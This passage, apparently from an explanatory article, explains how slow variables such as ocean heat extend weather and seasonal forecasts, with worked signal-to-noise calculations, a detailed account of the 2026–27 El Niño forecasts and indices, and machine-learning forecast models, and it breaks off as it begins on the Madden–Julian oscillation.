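# Slow-changing influences that extend forecasts: weather beyond two weeks and the pace of AI

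## Why a season can be predictable when a day is not

Weather forecasts for a particular day lose their value after about two weeks, but forecasts of averages can reach further. In autumn, forecasters can predict with modest skill whether the coming winter is likely to be wetter or milder than usual in some parts of the world. They can do this because parts of the climate system, above all the ocean, change far more slowly than the weather, and while their conditions last, they make some kinds of weather more likely. El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, is the best-known example. A slow variable is a quantity that influences what a forecaster wants to predict but changes much more slowly.

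Forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar problem. Nobody can name the day an AI system will first manage a given task, but the chip factories, data centers and budgets behind AI development take months or years to put in place, and outsiders can see many of them in advance. Researchers know far less about whether this helps predict what AI will be able to do than about when slow variables improve weather forecasts, which meteorologists have studied since the 1960s.

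Climatology is the long-run distribution of weather for a place and time of year. An anomaly is a value's departure from its climatological average. Skill is how much better a forecast does than a simple baseline, which is usually climatology for weather and a continued trend for something that grows steadily, such as AI performance. Meteorologists often express skill as the correlation between forecast anomalies and the anomalies that then occur, where 1 is perfect and 0 is worthless. For daily weather maps, they commonly treat 0.6 as the minimum for a useful forecast.

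### Where the two-week limit comes from

A forecast starts from measurements of the atmosphere, which always contain errors. Two nearly identical atmospheric states drift apart until they are no more alike than two days picked at random from the same season. Forecasters track this divergence with an ensemble, a set of runs of the same forecast with slightly different starting points or model settings. Once the ensemble spreads across the whole climatological range, the forecast adds no information beyond climatology.

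The meteorologist Edward Lorenz did much of the early work on how fast forecast errors grow. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reviewed the model experiments of the time, most of which showed small errors doubling every two to four days. Features too small for the models to resolve, such as individual clouds, add to the problem. Errors in them reach full size within a fraction of a day, and after a day or so they produce errors of about one degree and one meter per second in the large-scale pattern, which then double about every three days. At that rate, an error of one degree would grow to sixteen in twelve days, comparable to the weather's own swings, although in practice the growth slows before then. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day forecasting has an absolute limit of "a few weeks".

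Better measurements and finer models extend the forecast limit by less and less. Palmer (2024) gives an illustrative example in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. It assumes perfect observations and a model that can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead, whose only fault is that it treats the air inside each grid box as uniform. Halving the box size adds only three and a half days, because errors in the newly resolved features double twice as fast. Each further halving adds half as much as the one before, so the total, 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), cannot exceed 14 days however fine the grid. Whether such a limit exists depends on how much energy the atmosphere holds at small scales. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, found in a simplified two-dimensional model that the limit exists when energy falls off slowly enough from large eddies to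 small ones, and disappears when it falls off steeply.

Sources disagree about the origin of the two-week figure. Leung and colleagues credit a 1969 paper by Lorenz, which put the limit slightly above two weeks. Shen, Pielke and Zeng (2024), in *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who relied on an early global model in which errors doubled every five days. The 1969 paper estimated 16.8 days for the largest scale of motion, but Shen and colleagues argue that its highly simplified model could not establish a firm upper bound. Later, more realistic models give somewhat longer ranges. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, list estimates of about 15 days for the middle latitudes if today's starting errors shrank tenfold, 17 days for the middle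 latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics in near-perfect experiments, and about 23 days for ensembles. It seems best to read "two weeks" as a round number for an average. The range also varies with the starting state, and Palmer notes that it can be longer or shorter on a given occasion.

Vonich and Hakim present a more direct challenge. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted the starting state of each forecast to match what later happened. Across 732 start times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a subset of 61 optimized over a longer window, the correlation for large-scale pressure patterns stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days. Because the method requires knowing the outcome in advance, it shows that very good starting states exist, but not that anyone could find them in time. Some of the gain also came from offsetting GraphCast's flaws, since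 the same starting states reduced the error by at most 21% in a different AI model, Pangu-Weather.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about limits inferred from AI models. It shows that these models lack the explosive growth of tiny errors, and traces this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time stays skillful for 9.3 days. The version that steps one hour at a time stays skillful for only 2.0 days, and its errors grow in a way much closer to those in a physics-based model. A long forecast range in such a model is therefore weak evidence about the atmosphere itself. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do think the success of AI models calls for a fresh look at predictability theory, and the two-week figure may well change. But nothing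 here overturns it for real forecasts of particular days, made without knowledge of the outcome.

### Two kinds of predictability

Lorenz's 1975 paper then considered the possibility of predicting whether next winter as a whole will be colder than normal, even if nobody can predict the sequence of daily weather a season ahead. This depends mainly on whether some process keeps large errors below their maximum for a long time, and little on how fast small errors grow.

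Lorenz distinguished two kinds of prediction. Predictability of the first kind concerns what can follow, in chronological order, from the present state of the system, such as tomorrow's rain or the average temperature of next winter. Predictability of the second kind concerns how the system's statistics depend on the conditions imposed on it, and Lorenz's example was the effect on climate of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Such a prediction would describe the climate under doubled carbon dioxide without predicting when, or whether, the doubling will occur.

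Seasonal forecasting uses both kinds of predictability. Sea-surface temperature influences the weather and should vary more slowly than the weather does. If the range of weather differs more than trivially from one sea-surface pattern to another, a forecaster can beat climatology by predicting the average weather for the pattern at hand. This works as far ahead as the pattern itself can be predicted, and if the pattern changes slowly enough, assuming that it will persist gives a good forecast of it. Lorenz counted this as predictability of the first kind because the ocean is part of the system, but it becomes a problem of the second kind when a researcher fixes the ocean temperature in a model and studies the resulting weather.

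Much of the later research took that approach, called a boundary-value problem because the researcher prescribes the ocean and land surface, which form the atmosphere's lower boundary. In an initial-value problem, by contrast, the forecast depends on the starting state. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Intraseasonal to Interannual Climate Prediction and Predictability* (2010) warns that the boundary-value approach can overstate forecast skill, because it assumes perfect knowledge of the future ocean. The approach also leaves out the atmosphere's effect on the ocean.

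In a 1981 paper on monsoons, Charney and Jagadish Shukla argued that seasonal averages should be most predictable in the tropics, even where individual days are not. In the middle latitudes, storms cause large differences from one season to the next regardless of what the ocean does. This internal variability is weaker in the tropics, so sea-surface temperature and land conditions such as soil moisture explain more of the difference between years. These conditions change slowly enough to help forecast a season. According to the National Research Council, unusual wetness or dryness in the top meter of soil lasts for weeks to months, and unusual heat in the ocean can last for seasons or even years.

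### Between two weeks and two months

The distinction between initial-value and boundary-value forecasts breaks down in the subseasonal range, from about two weeks to two months ahead. The starting state of the atmosphere still has some influence, and the ocean already has some. The atmosphere also has slow patterns of its own, which a forecast can capture only if it starts from the right state. The National Academies' *Next Generation Earth System Prediction* (2016) concludes that work on this range has strongly blurred the distinction between the two kinds of forecast.

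Reichler and Roads (2003), in *The role of boundary and initial conditions for dynamical seasonal predictability*, measured how the two influences trade places. They ran a global model of the US weather service from 15 December to the end of March for 22 winters, in ensembles of ten or twenty, and repeated the exercise with different information withheld:

- One set of runs had a correct starting state and the observed sea-surface temperatures throughout.
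- Another had the correct starting state, but then only the average seasonal cycle of ocean temperature.
- Another had the observed ocean, but a randomly chosen starting state.
- A last set had the observed ocean and a starting state that was in balance with it, but with the wrong individual weather systems.

They scored every set against the fully informed runs, treating each of those runs in turn as the real atmosphere. The score was the correlation of anomalies in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard summary of the large-scale flow about five and a half kilometers up.

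Over the Northern Hemisphere, the ocean made no visible difference for roughly the first ten days. Runs with only the correct ocean overtook runs with only a correct starting state at about 27 days, or at about three weeks in winters with a strong El Niño or its cold counterpart, La Niña. By day 30, the runs with only a correct starting state had no skill left. In the Southern Hemisphere summer, the ocean-only runs took 46 days to overtake them. Runs that started from balanced but wrong weather took 30 to 40 days to match those with both the correct starting state and the correct ocean. Reichler and Roads explained this by wave size. Errors in ordinary storm systems peaked after about 20 days, while errors in the few largest waves, which circle the planet, kept growing slowly until about day 40.

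Late in the winter, when the starting state no longer mattered, the fully informed runs still had a correlation of about 0.1 for the flow at a single moment, which is far too low to help anyone plan for a particular day. The correlation for the seasonal average over the same region was about 0.35. The single-moment correlation was near 0.2 in winters with strong El Niño or La Niña and well below 0.1 in neutral ones.

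These are upper limits for one model that is more than twenty years old. When Reichler and Roads compared January–March forecasts for the North Pacific and North America with the real atmosphere, the average correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.33. Even 0.33 overstates real forecasting skill, because the model was given the observed ocean temperatures for the whole winter, which no forecaster has in December. The order of the results will probably hold up better than the numbers. In the third and fourth weeks, the influence of the starting state is fading and the ocean's influence is real but hard to detect over so short a period, so neither helps a forecaster much alone.

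### A worked example: averaging

Why should the same ocean give a correlation of 0.1 for a moment and 0.35 for a season? The National Academies describe the standard way of thinking about it, which is to split an anomaly into a predictable signal and unpredictable noise:

anomaly = signal + noise

Suppose a daily temperature anomaly has a total variance of 1. A slow variable supplies a signal with variance S = 0.1, and the remaining variance, N = 0.9, is weather noise. Assume for now that the signal does not change and the forecaster knows it exactly. The noise persists a little, since a cold day tends to follow a cold day, so let its correlation be ρ = 0.7 from one day to the next, ρ² = 0.49 after two days, and ρᵏ after k days.

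For an average over T days, the signal is the same every day and its variance stays at S. The noise partly cancels, and its variance falls to

N(T) = (N / T²) × [T + 2(T−1)ρ + 2(T−2)ρ² + … + 2ρ^(T−1)]

The correlation between the known signal and the outcome is then

r = √( S / (S + N(T)) )

For a single day this gives √(0.1 / 1.0), or about 0.32. For a 7-day mean, the noise variance drops to 0.47 and the correlation rises to 0.42. For a 90-day mean, the noise variance is 0.055 and the correlation is 0.80. The gain from one week is small because neighboring days are alike. With ρ = 0.7, averaging seven days reduces the noise about as much as averaging two unrelated days would, and averaging ninety days reduces it about as much as averaging sixteen.

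Suppose the signal is one standard deviation above normal and the noise follows a bell curve. The chance that a given day is warmer than average is then 63%, compared with 50% under climatology. For the 90-day mean, the chance is 91%, even though the forecaster knows no more about the slow variable. However, the seasonal forecast does not show which of the ninety days will be cold.

In the example, the ratio of signal to noise, measured in standard deviations, climbs from 0.33 for one day to 1.35 for ninety. In Reichler and Roads's fully informed model runs for the Northern Hemisphere, it climbed only from 0.3 to 0.7, presumably because real weather noise includes slow swings that a day-to-day correlation of 0.7 does not capture. It rose from 0.6 to 1.2 in the tropics and from 0.9 to 2.3 in strong El Niño and La Niña winters, which agrees with what Charney and Shukla had argued.

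### How persistence limits the range

A signal that never changes is unrealistic. A more realistic one keeps the same typical size, but the correlation between its value today and its value t days later falls as exp(−t/τ), where τ measures how long the signal persists. The correlation is 0.37 after τ days and 0.05 after 3τ days. Today's signal then has a correlation of 0.32 × exp(−t/τ) with the anomaly on a single day t days ahead. The table shows the results of the same calculation for averages, with the same 10% signal and the same noise.

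| Persistence of the signal (τ) | Mean of next 7 days | Mean of days 15–21 | Mean of next 90 days | Mean of days 91–180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 30 days | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 180 days | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| No decay | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With τ = 180 days, the forecast for the season after next is about as good as the forecast for next week. With τ = 30 days, the third week is still worth forecasting, but the season after next is not. Averaging also stops helping once the window is much longer than the signal lasts. With τ = 10 days, the 90-day mean has a lower correlation than the 7-day mean because most of those 90 days come after today's signal has faded.

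### Three conditions for a useful slow variable

Three conditions follow from the example and Lorenz's argument about the sea surface, and they apply to a chip factory as much as to an ocean.

1. The slow variable persists, or forecasters can predict it.
2. Forecasters can observe its present value.
3. It moves the target enough to matter.

For a single day the conditions multiply. If the correlation between the measured value of the slow variable and its true value is q, and the measurement errors are unrelated to the weather, the correlation of the forecast with the outcome is

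r = q × exp(−t/τ) × √( S / (S + N) )

with one factor for observation, one for persistence and one for the size of the effect. A near-zero value in any of them ruins the forecast, however good the others are. Averages behave in much the same way: with q = 0.5, the 0.40 in the table for days 91–180 drops to 0.20.

The simplest way to predict a slow variable is to assume that it will persist. Some patterns also go through a recognizable life cycle, so a forecaster who identifies the current stage can predict the next. Both methods eventually fail. Lorenz pointed out that an influence that does not repeat regularly must itself become unpredictable at long enough range, and the weather that depends on it then becomes unpredictable too.

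The size of the effect is the hardest of the three to establish. Lorenz worried that weather varies far more under any one sea-surface pattern than average weather differs between patterns, so a small sample can show a false difference or hide a real one. Small samples are still a problem. In a record of 22 winters, a correlation has to exceed about 0.42 to pass the usual 5% test of significance, and many real seasonal effects are weaker than that.

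Whether an effect is big enough to matter also depends on the baseline. Lorenz observed that a forecast of no new ice age within a century is almost certain to be excellent compared with a very long-term average. The same forecast has no skill compared with the climate of the past few decades. For AI, a continued trend is a similarly demanding baseline because it already includes the effects of the chip factories and data centers behind past growth. News of another factory or data center adds skill only if it gives a reason to expect growth to depart from the trend.

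## El Niño: the forecasts for winter 2026–27

El Niño adds more skill to seasonal forecasts than any other known slow variable. El Niño and La Niña form a cycle called the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO). An El Niño usually builds through the northern summer and autumn, peaks around December and fades the following spring. In November 2026 a very strong one was under way. US forecasters had put the chance of an El Niño above 50% in March, while La Niña was still present, so 2026 is a test of how far ahead forecasters can predict ocean conditions. Winter weather on land is harder to predict, even with a correct ocean forecast.

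### How the Pacific warms

In a normal year, trade winds blow from east to west along the equator and push warm surface water toward Indonesia, where it piles up in a deep layer. Off South America the warm layer is thin, and cold water rises to replace the surface water that the wind carries away. The thermocline, the boundary between the warm upper water and the cold water beneath, is therefore deep in the west and shallow in the east.

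The meteorologist Jacob Bjerknes explained in 1969 how wind and sea temperature sustain each other. Air rises over the warm western water, sinks over the cool east and flows back west along the surface as the trade wind. The temperature contrast drives the wind, and the wind maintains the contrast. The same feedback can also break the pattern down:

1. The trade winds weaken, often during a burst of westerly wind over the western Pacific.
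2. The change in wind sets off a Kelvin wave, a broad pulse that travels east along the equator for two or three months and pushes the thermocline down as it passes.
3. With the thermocline deeper in the east, the water that wells up there is less cold, and the surface warms.
4. The contrast between east and west shrinks, so the trade winds weaken further, and the warming grows.

The Climate Prediction Center, the US government office that issues the country's official El Niño forecasts, reports in its briefing *ENSO* (2026) that such waves began in December 2025 and in January, March and June 2026.

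This feedback accounts for the growth of an El Niño but not for its end, or for the months of warning beforehand. Both depend on heat stored below the surface. During an El Niño the altered winds gradually drive warm water away from the equator toward higher latitudes. The warm layer along the equator thins until cold water reaches the surface again in the east, and a La Niña often follows. Under La Niña's strong trade winds the layer slowly refills. In 1997 the climate scientist Fei-Fei Jin reduced this cycle of discharge and recharge to two equations:

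dT/dt = aT + bh

dh/dt = −cT − dh

Here T is the surface temperature anomaly in the eastern Pacific, and h is how much deeper than average the warm layer is along the equator. The term aT is Bjerknes's feedback minus the heat the surface loses to the air. A deep warm layer heats the surface (bh), a warm surface leads to discharge (−cT), and the depth anomaly also decays on its own (−dh).

The months of memory come from the stored heat, h. If a and d are zero, the surface starts at its normal temperature and the stored heat starts at its maximum, then T follows a sine wave with a period of 2π/√(bc). With a four-year period, T reaches 38% of its peak after three months, 71% after six and 92% after nine. These percentages are only an illustration, because the real cycle is irregular and returns every two to seven years. In this example, a forecaster who looked only at the starting surface temperature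 and assumed it would persist would predict no El Niño.

Conditions in April 2026 were much like that starting point. Forecasters usually track El Niño with Niño-3.4, the average temperature anomaly in a box that straddles the equator between 120°W and 170°W. The Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) for 9 April put the latest weekly value at −0.2°C, close to average, but temperatures below the surface had risen for five months in a row. The Center cited that heat and westerly winds over the western Pacific as its reasons for expecting El Niño.

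By late November the discharge seemed to have begun, though the surface was still very warm. According to the Climate Prediction Center, the excess heat below the surface in the central and eastern Pacific had been shrinking since mid-October, and unusually cold water at depth in the west had spread as far as the Date Line.

### The 1986 forecast and the spring barrier

In June 1986, Mark Cane, Stephen Zebiak and Sean Dolan, of Columbia University's Lamont observatory, published *Experimental forecasts of El Niño*, the first El Niño forecast made with a physical model. The model covered only the tropical Pacific, left out daily weather, and calculated only departures from the normal seasonal cycle. The wind moved the model's ocean, a layer of warm water above a cold one, and the temperature of the sea surface changed the wind.

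Few measurements of the thermocline existed at the time, so Cane and colleagues drove the model ocean with observed winds up to the starting date to estimate where the warm water had gone. They then let the model's ocean and atmosphere run forward together. They tested this method on past events, found useful skill a year or more ahead, and forecast an El Niño for later in 1986. One developed somewhat later than the model had indicated and lasted into early 1988.

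One success is weak evidence, and the model later failed to predict the El Niño of 1997–98, one of the strongest on record. Dake Chen and colleagues at Lamont found that the forecast improved greatly when they used sea-level measurements to correct the ocean's starting state in the model. The stored heat was therefore probably detectable beforehand but missing from the model's starting state. The Climate Prediction Center's *Forecast Forum* (2026) still includes a descendant of the 1986 model, and warns users to expect "only modest skill" from El Niño predictions.

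Forecasts are also less accurate when they span the northern spring. Meteorologists call this the spring predictability barrier, and the United Nations' World Meteorological Organization (WMO) places it between February and May in its May update (WMO 2026). In those months the temperature contrast across the Pacific is weakest and wind and ocean influence each other less, so the surface temperature in March is a poor guide to July's. As the feedback strengthens through summer, it amplifies any small anomalies, including those from wind bursts that nobody could have forecast in March. In Jin's equations, this means letting the parameter *a* vary with the season and adding random wind. A June forecast for December is therefore much more reliable than a February forecast for August, though both look six months ahead.

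Heat below the surface helps somewhat with forecasts made across the barrier, but it does not determine the outcome. In spring 2014 a large pulse of warm water crossed the Pacific, and many forecasters expected a major El Niño. The winds needed to sustain the warming did not develop that summer, conditions stayed borderline into the winter, and the major El Niño came a year later.

### What forecasters said in 2026

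In March 2026 the main forecasters gave El Niño different chances of emerging, partly because their forecasts covered different months. The Climate Prediction Center put the chance at 62% for June–August, according to The Watchers' *El Niño forecast in 2026 as La Niña weakens* (2026). WMO's *ENSO neutral conditions expected as La Niña fades* (2026) put it at about 40% for May–July, with neutral conditions more likely. The March *ENSO Forecast* (2026) from the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) at Columbia University put it as high as 72–80% for later in the year. WMO and IRI both warned about the spring barrier.

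Over the next two months forecasters became confident that El Niño would come, but remained unsure how strong it would be. In April the Climate Prediction Center still considered anything from neutral conditions to a very strong El Niño possible by winter. It gave a one-in-four chance that Niño-3.4 would reach 2.0°C, its threshold for a very strong event, and said this depended largely on westerly winds continuing through the summer. GFDL's *April 2026 El Niño Predictions* (2026), based on the US government laboratory's own model, similarly described a moderate-to-strong event by fall as unusually likely, but noted that the spread among the model's runs limited confidence in the strength. In May the Climate Prediction Center gave El Niño a 96% chance of being present in December–February, but gave no strength category more than a 37% chance.

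The table shows the Center's forecasts through the year. The March figures come from The Watchers and the August figures from Reuters (2026). "Record" means a three-month average of at least 2.5°C, higher than any since 1950. All temperatures use the relative scale that the Center adopted in February 2026, which subtracts the average anomaly of the whole tropics.

| Issued | Latest Niño-3.4 value | Chance of El Niño | Chance of a given strength |
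|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | La Niña still present | 62% for June–August | — |
| 9 April | −0.2°C (week) | 61% for May–July | 25% for 2.0°C or more |
| 14 May | +0.4°C (week) | 82% for May–July, 96% for December–February | No category above 37% |
| June | — | Near 100% for October–December | 62% for 2.0°C or more in October–December |
| 13 August | — | El Niño present | Over 90% for very strong, 69% for a record October–December |
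| 10 September | +1.8°C (August) | El Niño present | 75% for a record October–December |
| 8 October | +2.1°C (September) | El Niño present | 83% for a record October–December |
| 12 November | +2.5°C (October) | El Niño present | About 60% for a record October–December |

The forecast changed most as spring ended, when the chance of a very strong event rose from 25% in April to 62% in June. Forecasters could have learned little of this earlier, because the April forecast depended on summer winds that had not yet blown.

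The ocean then warmed faster than the Climate Prediction Center had expected. The Center's *Official NOAA CPC ENSO Strength Probabilities* (2026) for June gave only a 26% chance that the August–October average would reach 2.0°C. The official value was 2.0°C.

These forecasts were good at predicting whether El Niño would occur. El Niño is present in roughly one winter in three, so the 96% chance given seven months ahead was far above the climatological rate, and El Niño did occur. A forecast that assumed existing conditions would persist would have failed, since the Pacific went from La Niña in February to El Niño by summer. However, one event cannot show that the probabilities were well judged, because someone who predicted El Niño every year would also have been right in 2026.

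The forecasts of a record have done worse. On 8 October the Climate Prediction Center gave a 54% chance of a record average for September–November. September had averaged 2.1°C and October then averaged 2.5°C, so a record would have required a November average of 2.9°C. The latest weekly value in the Center's 30 November briefing is 2.4°C, so the record was almost certainly missed, even though the Center issued the forecast when a third of the period was already over.

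October–December could still set a record on this index, but the 83% chance forecast in early October now looks too high. The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) of 12 November had already cut it to about 60%. If November as a whole averages 2.4°C, December has to reach 2.6°C for a record. December may need to be warmer still, because the official three-month index uses a different temperature dataset from the monthly values. The monthly values for August to October average 2.13°C, against the official 2.0°C, and if that gap persists, December would need about 3.0°C. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded numbers and one week's value for all of November, but it suggests that the odds of a record were below 60% by the end of November. An 83% forecast should fail about one time in six, so a miss would not by itself show that the Center was overconfident.

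### Why the published temperatures differ

Some agencies forecast much larger numbers than these. WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for November-December-January 2026* (2026), issued on 21 October, forecast an average Niño-3.4 anomaly of about +3.8°C for November–January. Mersereau (2026) reports in *Latest forecast calls for a historic El Niño to peak this winter* that the US forecast in September peaked at +2.7°C for October–December.

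Most of the difference comes from the choice of index. The traditional index compares the temperature in the Niño-3.4 box with a 30-year average for the same place. As the oceans warm, that average falls behind, a problem that NOAA's *Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* (2026) gives as the reason for the American change. (NOAA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, is the Center's parent agency.) The relative index removes the background warming:

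relative index = k × (Niño-3.4 anomaly − average anomaly of the tropics from 20°S to 20°N)

The factor k rescales the result so that it varies as much as the traditional index. The subtraction also makes physical sense, because tropical rain tends to gather where the water is warmer than its surroundings. If all of the tropics warm by one degree, the traditional index rises by one degree, but the temperature differences that move the rain stay the same.

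In September 2026 the traditional index stood at +2.84°C, according to IRI's *ENSO Forecast* (2026) for October, and the relative index at +2.1°C. In mid-October the traditional weekly value was +3.3°C, against a relative value of +2.5°C for the month. The two indices therefore differed by about 0.7 or 0.8°C. Subtracting 0.8°C from WMO's forecast leaves 3.0°C, still above the US forecast of 2.7°C. The two forecasts also target slightly different months and use different methods. WMO averages several centers' models, while a team of about ten people sets the US outlook after weighing models and observations. The index also depends on the temperature dataset. NOAA's *El Niño Index Dashboard*, which draws on a reconstruction of historical sea temperatures, puts the traditional index at only 2.72°C for October.

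The +3.8°C figure is also a forecast, and it may be too warm. A relative value of 2.4°C at the end of November corresponds to roughly 3.2°C on the traditional scale, so the Pacific would have to warm sharply in December for the three-month average to reach 3.8°C. WMO took the narrow spread among its models as a sign of high confidence, but models can agree because they share an error.

The definitions also help explain why sources seem to disagree about whether this El Niño has set a record. WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026), dated 3 December, already calls it the strongest since 1950. On the relative index, Mersereau reports that the record is 2.4°C, from the winter of 1982–83, and the latest official three-month value is 2.0°C. The threshold for declaring an El Niño also varies. WMO's *Understanding ENSO Indices* (2026) lists it as 0.5°C for the US center and 0.8°C for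 the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. A forecast of "a record El Niño" is therefore hard to check unless it specifies the index and the months.

### From a warm ocean to winter weather

The WMO puts the chance that El Niño lasts through March 2027 at nearly 100%, but no forecaster can be nearly that confident that a particular place will have a wet winter.

The University of Miami's *The ENSO Update* (2026) explains that warm water in the central and eastern Pacific moves the region's thunderstorms east, which shifts jet streams and storm tracks far away. A link between a disturbance in one region and the weather in a distant one is called a teleconnection. The tropical part of this teleconnection was firmly in place by autumn 2026, with heavy rain from the central to the eastern Pacific and unusually dry conditions over Indonesia. The National Research Council notes that the distant response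 is less predictable than the ocean temperature behind it, because chaos in the atmosphere limits how much of the signal reaches distant regions.

One fairly dependable effect of El Niño is to strengthen the high-level winds over the tropical Atlantic that tear young hurricanes apart. Mersereau reported on 10 September that the Atlantic had not yet produced a hurricane in 2026, and attributed this largely to El Niño. The season was then within a day of the record for the latest first hurricane since satellite observations began in 1966.

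The Climate Prediction Center forecasts winter rain and temperature as probabilities. It sorts the winters of a 30-year reference period into three equal groups, below, near and above normal, so each group has a 33% chance without a forecast. A seasonal outlook moves some of that probability from one group to another. In August the outlook for December–February showed a higher chance of above-normal rain in southern California, according to KTVU's *This year's El Niño will likely be strongest on record* (2026). CLIMAS's *August 2026* (2026), from a climate program at the University of Arizona, gave the same outlook for the Southwest from fall to spring. It added that a stronger El Niño does not necessarily affect the season's weather more.

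How far can a strong El Niño move these odds? Suppose that the correlation between the El Niño index and a region's winter rainfall is 0.4, that both follow bell curves, and that the index is two standard deviations above average. The expected rainfall is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 standard deviations above average. The remaining uncertainty is √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92 standard deviations, hardly less than the full range of ordinary winters. The three groups get these probabilities:

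| | Below normal | Near normal | Above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Strong El Niño, correlation 0.4 | 9% | 25% | 66% |

This forecast would be valuable to someone who manages a reservoir, but it leaves a 19% chance of a drier-than-average winter even if the ocean forecast is perfect. In *Historic El Nino and La Nina Precipitation Analyses*, Null (2026) cataloged US precipitation in El Niño winters since 1981 and found that conditions varied widely, even among events of similar strength, and were sometimes very atypical.

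Climate.us' *Polar vortex takeover over the ENSO blog* (2026) describes a sudden disruption of the winds high above the Arctic in the autumn, which may affect US weather this winter independently of El Niño.

### Southern California in 2015–16

The best-known case of an El Niño winter failing to bring the expected rain was 2015–16, when storms went mostly to the north and downtown Los Angeles received about two-thirds of its normal rainfall for the year. California was in its fourth year of severe drought, and many people expected it to end. One of the strongest El Niños on record was under way, as models had predicted for months, and official outlooks favored a wet winter in southern California. The strong El Niños of 1982–83 and 1997–98 had both brought very heavy rain to the state.

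Benjamin Cash and Natalie Burls studied the episode in *Predictable and Unpredictable Aspects of U.S. West Coast Rainfall and El Niño* (2019). They found that El Niño was correlated with southern California's winter rain but explained at most a third of the differences between years. In past forecasts from a group of North American models, the link was about as weak in individual runs as it is in nature. It looked far stronger when Cash and Burls averaged the runs, as forecasters routinely do, because averaging removes the unpredictable part of the weather, which a real winter still contains. They concluded that unpredicted variations in the winds high in the atmosphere were largely responsible for the dry winter.

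A third of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. In the calculation above, that would cut the chance of a drier-than-average winter from 19% to 8%. So even on the most generous reading of the historical link, southern California should have a drier-than-average winter in about one strong El Niño in twelve, and on a more cautious reading, one in five. Forecasters who favored rain in 2015 were not necessarily wrong. The mistake was to treat the outlook as a certainty, which was easy to do because the ocean signal was so strong.

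Some researchers have suggested a more specific cause. The warmest anomalies in 2015–16 lay farther west than in 1982–83 and 1997–98, which could have displaced the tropical storms and, through them, the jet stream. If so, rain is somewhat more likely in 2026–27, because this event is concentrated in the east. In its 30 November briefing, the Climate Prediction Center reported weekly anomalies of 5.2°C off the coast of South America and only 0.3°C near the Date Line. But the argument rests on three or four very strong events, and with so few, nearly any difference between them could seem to explain the rainfall.

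### What machine learning adds

Machine-learning models learn the relation between today's ocean and a later El Niño from examples, without equations for wind and water. The main obstacle is that good observations cover only a few dozen events. To get more examples, Yoo-Geun Ham, Jeong-Hwan Kim and Jing-Jia Luo used climate models in *Deep learning for multi-year ENSO forecasts* (2019). They trained an image-recognition type of neural network on maps of sea-surface temperature and upper-ocean heat, most of which came from thousands of simulated years. They then adjusted the network with a reconstruction of the real ocean from 1871 to 1973 and tested it on the years from 1984 to 2017.

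In that test, the correlation between the network's predictions and the observed Niño-3.4 index stayed above 0.5 for forecasts up to 17 months ahead. For the physical models in the comparison, it fell below 0.5 at about a year or sooner. The network also lost less skill at the spring barrier. Its inputs included upper-ocean heat, so it may have done better because it made better use of the slow variable that Jin's equations describe.

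Later work supports that explanation. In *Explainable El Niño predictability from climate mode interactions* (2024), Sen Zhao and colleagues extended Jin's two equations to include slow temperature patterns in other oceans. Their small set of equations, without a neural network, produced useful forecasts 16 to 18 months ahead, about as far as the best deep-learning models. Machine learning therefore seems to have mostly revealed information that conventional models failed to use, rather than a new source of information.

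By 2025 researchers had moved from predicting a single index to simulating the whole ocean. Zijie Guo and colleagues trained a model called ORCA-DL to predict the three-dimensional state of the global ocean. In *Data-driven global ocean modeling for seasonal to decadal prediction* (2025), they reported that it predicted El Niño better than leading physical models. Such models need little computing power to run, so forecasters can run large ensembles.

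All these scores come from forecasts of past years. A test period such as 1984–2017 contains only about ten El Niños, and researchers who compare many designs on the same few events may choose one that fits them by luck. Official practice has so far changed less than the research. The Climate Prediction Center's *Forecast Forum* names older statistical and physical models, along with IRI's compilation of forecasts from many groups.

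Machine learning has made less difference to predicting the weather from ocean conditions. In *Skilful global seasonal predictions from a machine learning weather model trained on reanalysis data* (2025), Chris Kent and colleagues used ACE2, an AI model of the atmosphere, to simulate 23 past winters, holding each year's early-November ocean anomalies fixed. ACE2 was skilful in much the same parts of the world as a leading physical model. Its forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, the pressure pattern that largely decides whether a European winter is mild and stormy or cold and calm, had a correlation of 0.47 with what happened, only just above what chance could plausibly produce in so few winters. ACE2 also showed signs of trouble with the winter of 2009–10, whose extreme conditions lay outside its training data. An El Niño at or near record strength could be similarly difficult for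 any model that has learned only from past events.

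## The Madden–Julian oscillation: a tropical signal that lasts for weeks

The Madden–Julian oscillation is a band of storms and winds, thousands of kilometers across, that moves east around the tropics and returns every 30 to 60 days. Its recognizable cycle makes it one of the main sources of skill in subseasonal forecasts, whereas El Niño changes too slowly to help forecasters distinguish one week from the next. Unlike El Niño, the oscillation is part of the atmosphere, but it can help to start an El Niño by bringing bursts of westerly wind over the western Pacific.

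### What Madden and Julian found

Roland Madden and Paul Julian, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, found the oscillation while trying to study tropical waves lasting four or five days, as Madden (2023) recalls in *A pioneering time of discoveries in large-scale tropical meteorology*. At a conference in 1970, a US Air Force meteorologist remarked that the records used in such studies, including Madden's own 47 days of data, were too short. Madden and Julian therefore used the longest record they could find, 3,584 days of balloon measurements from Canton Island in the central Pacific.

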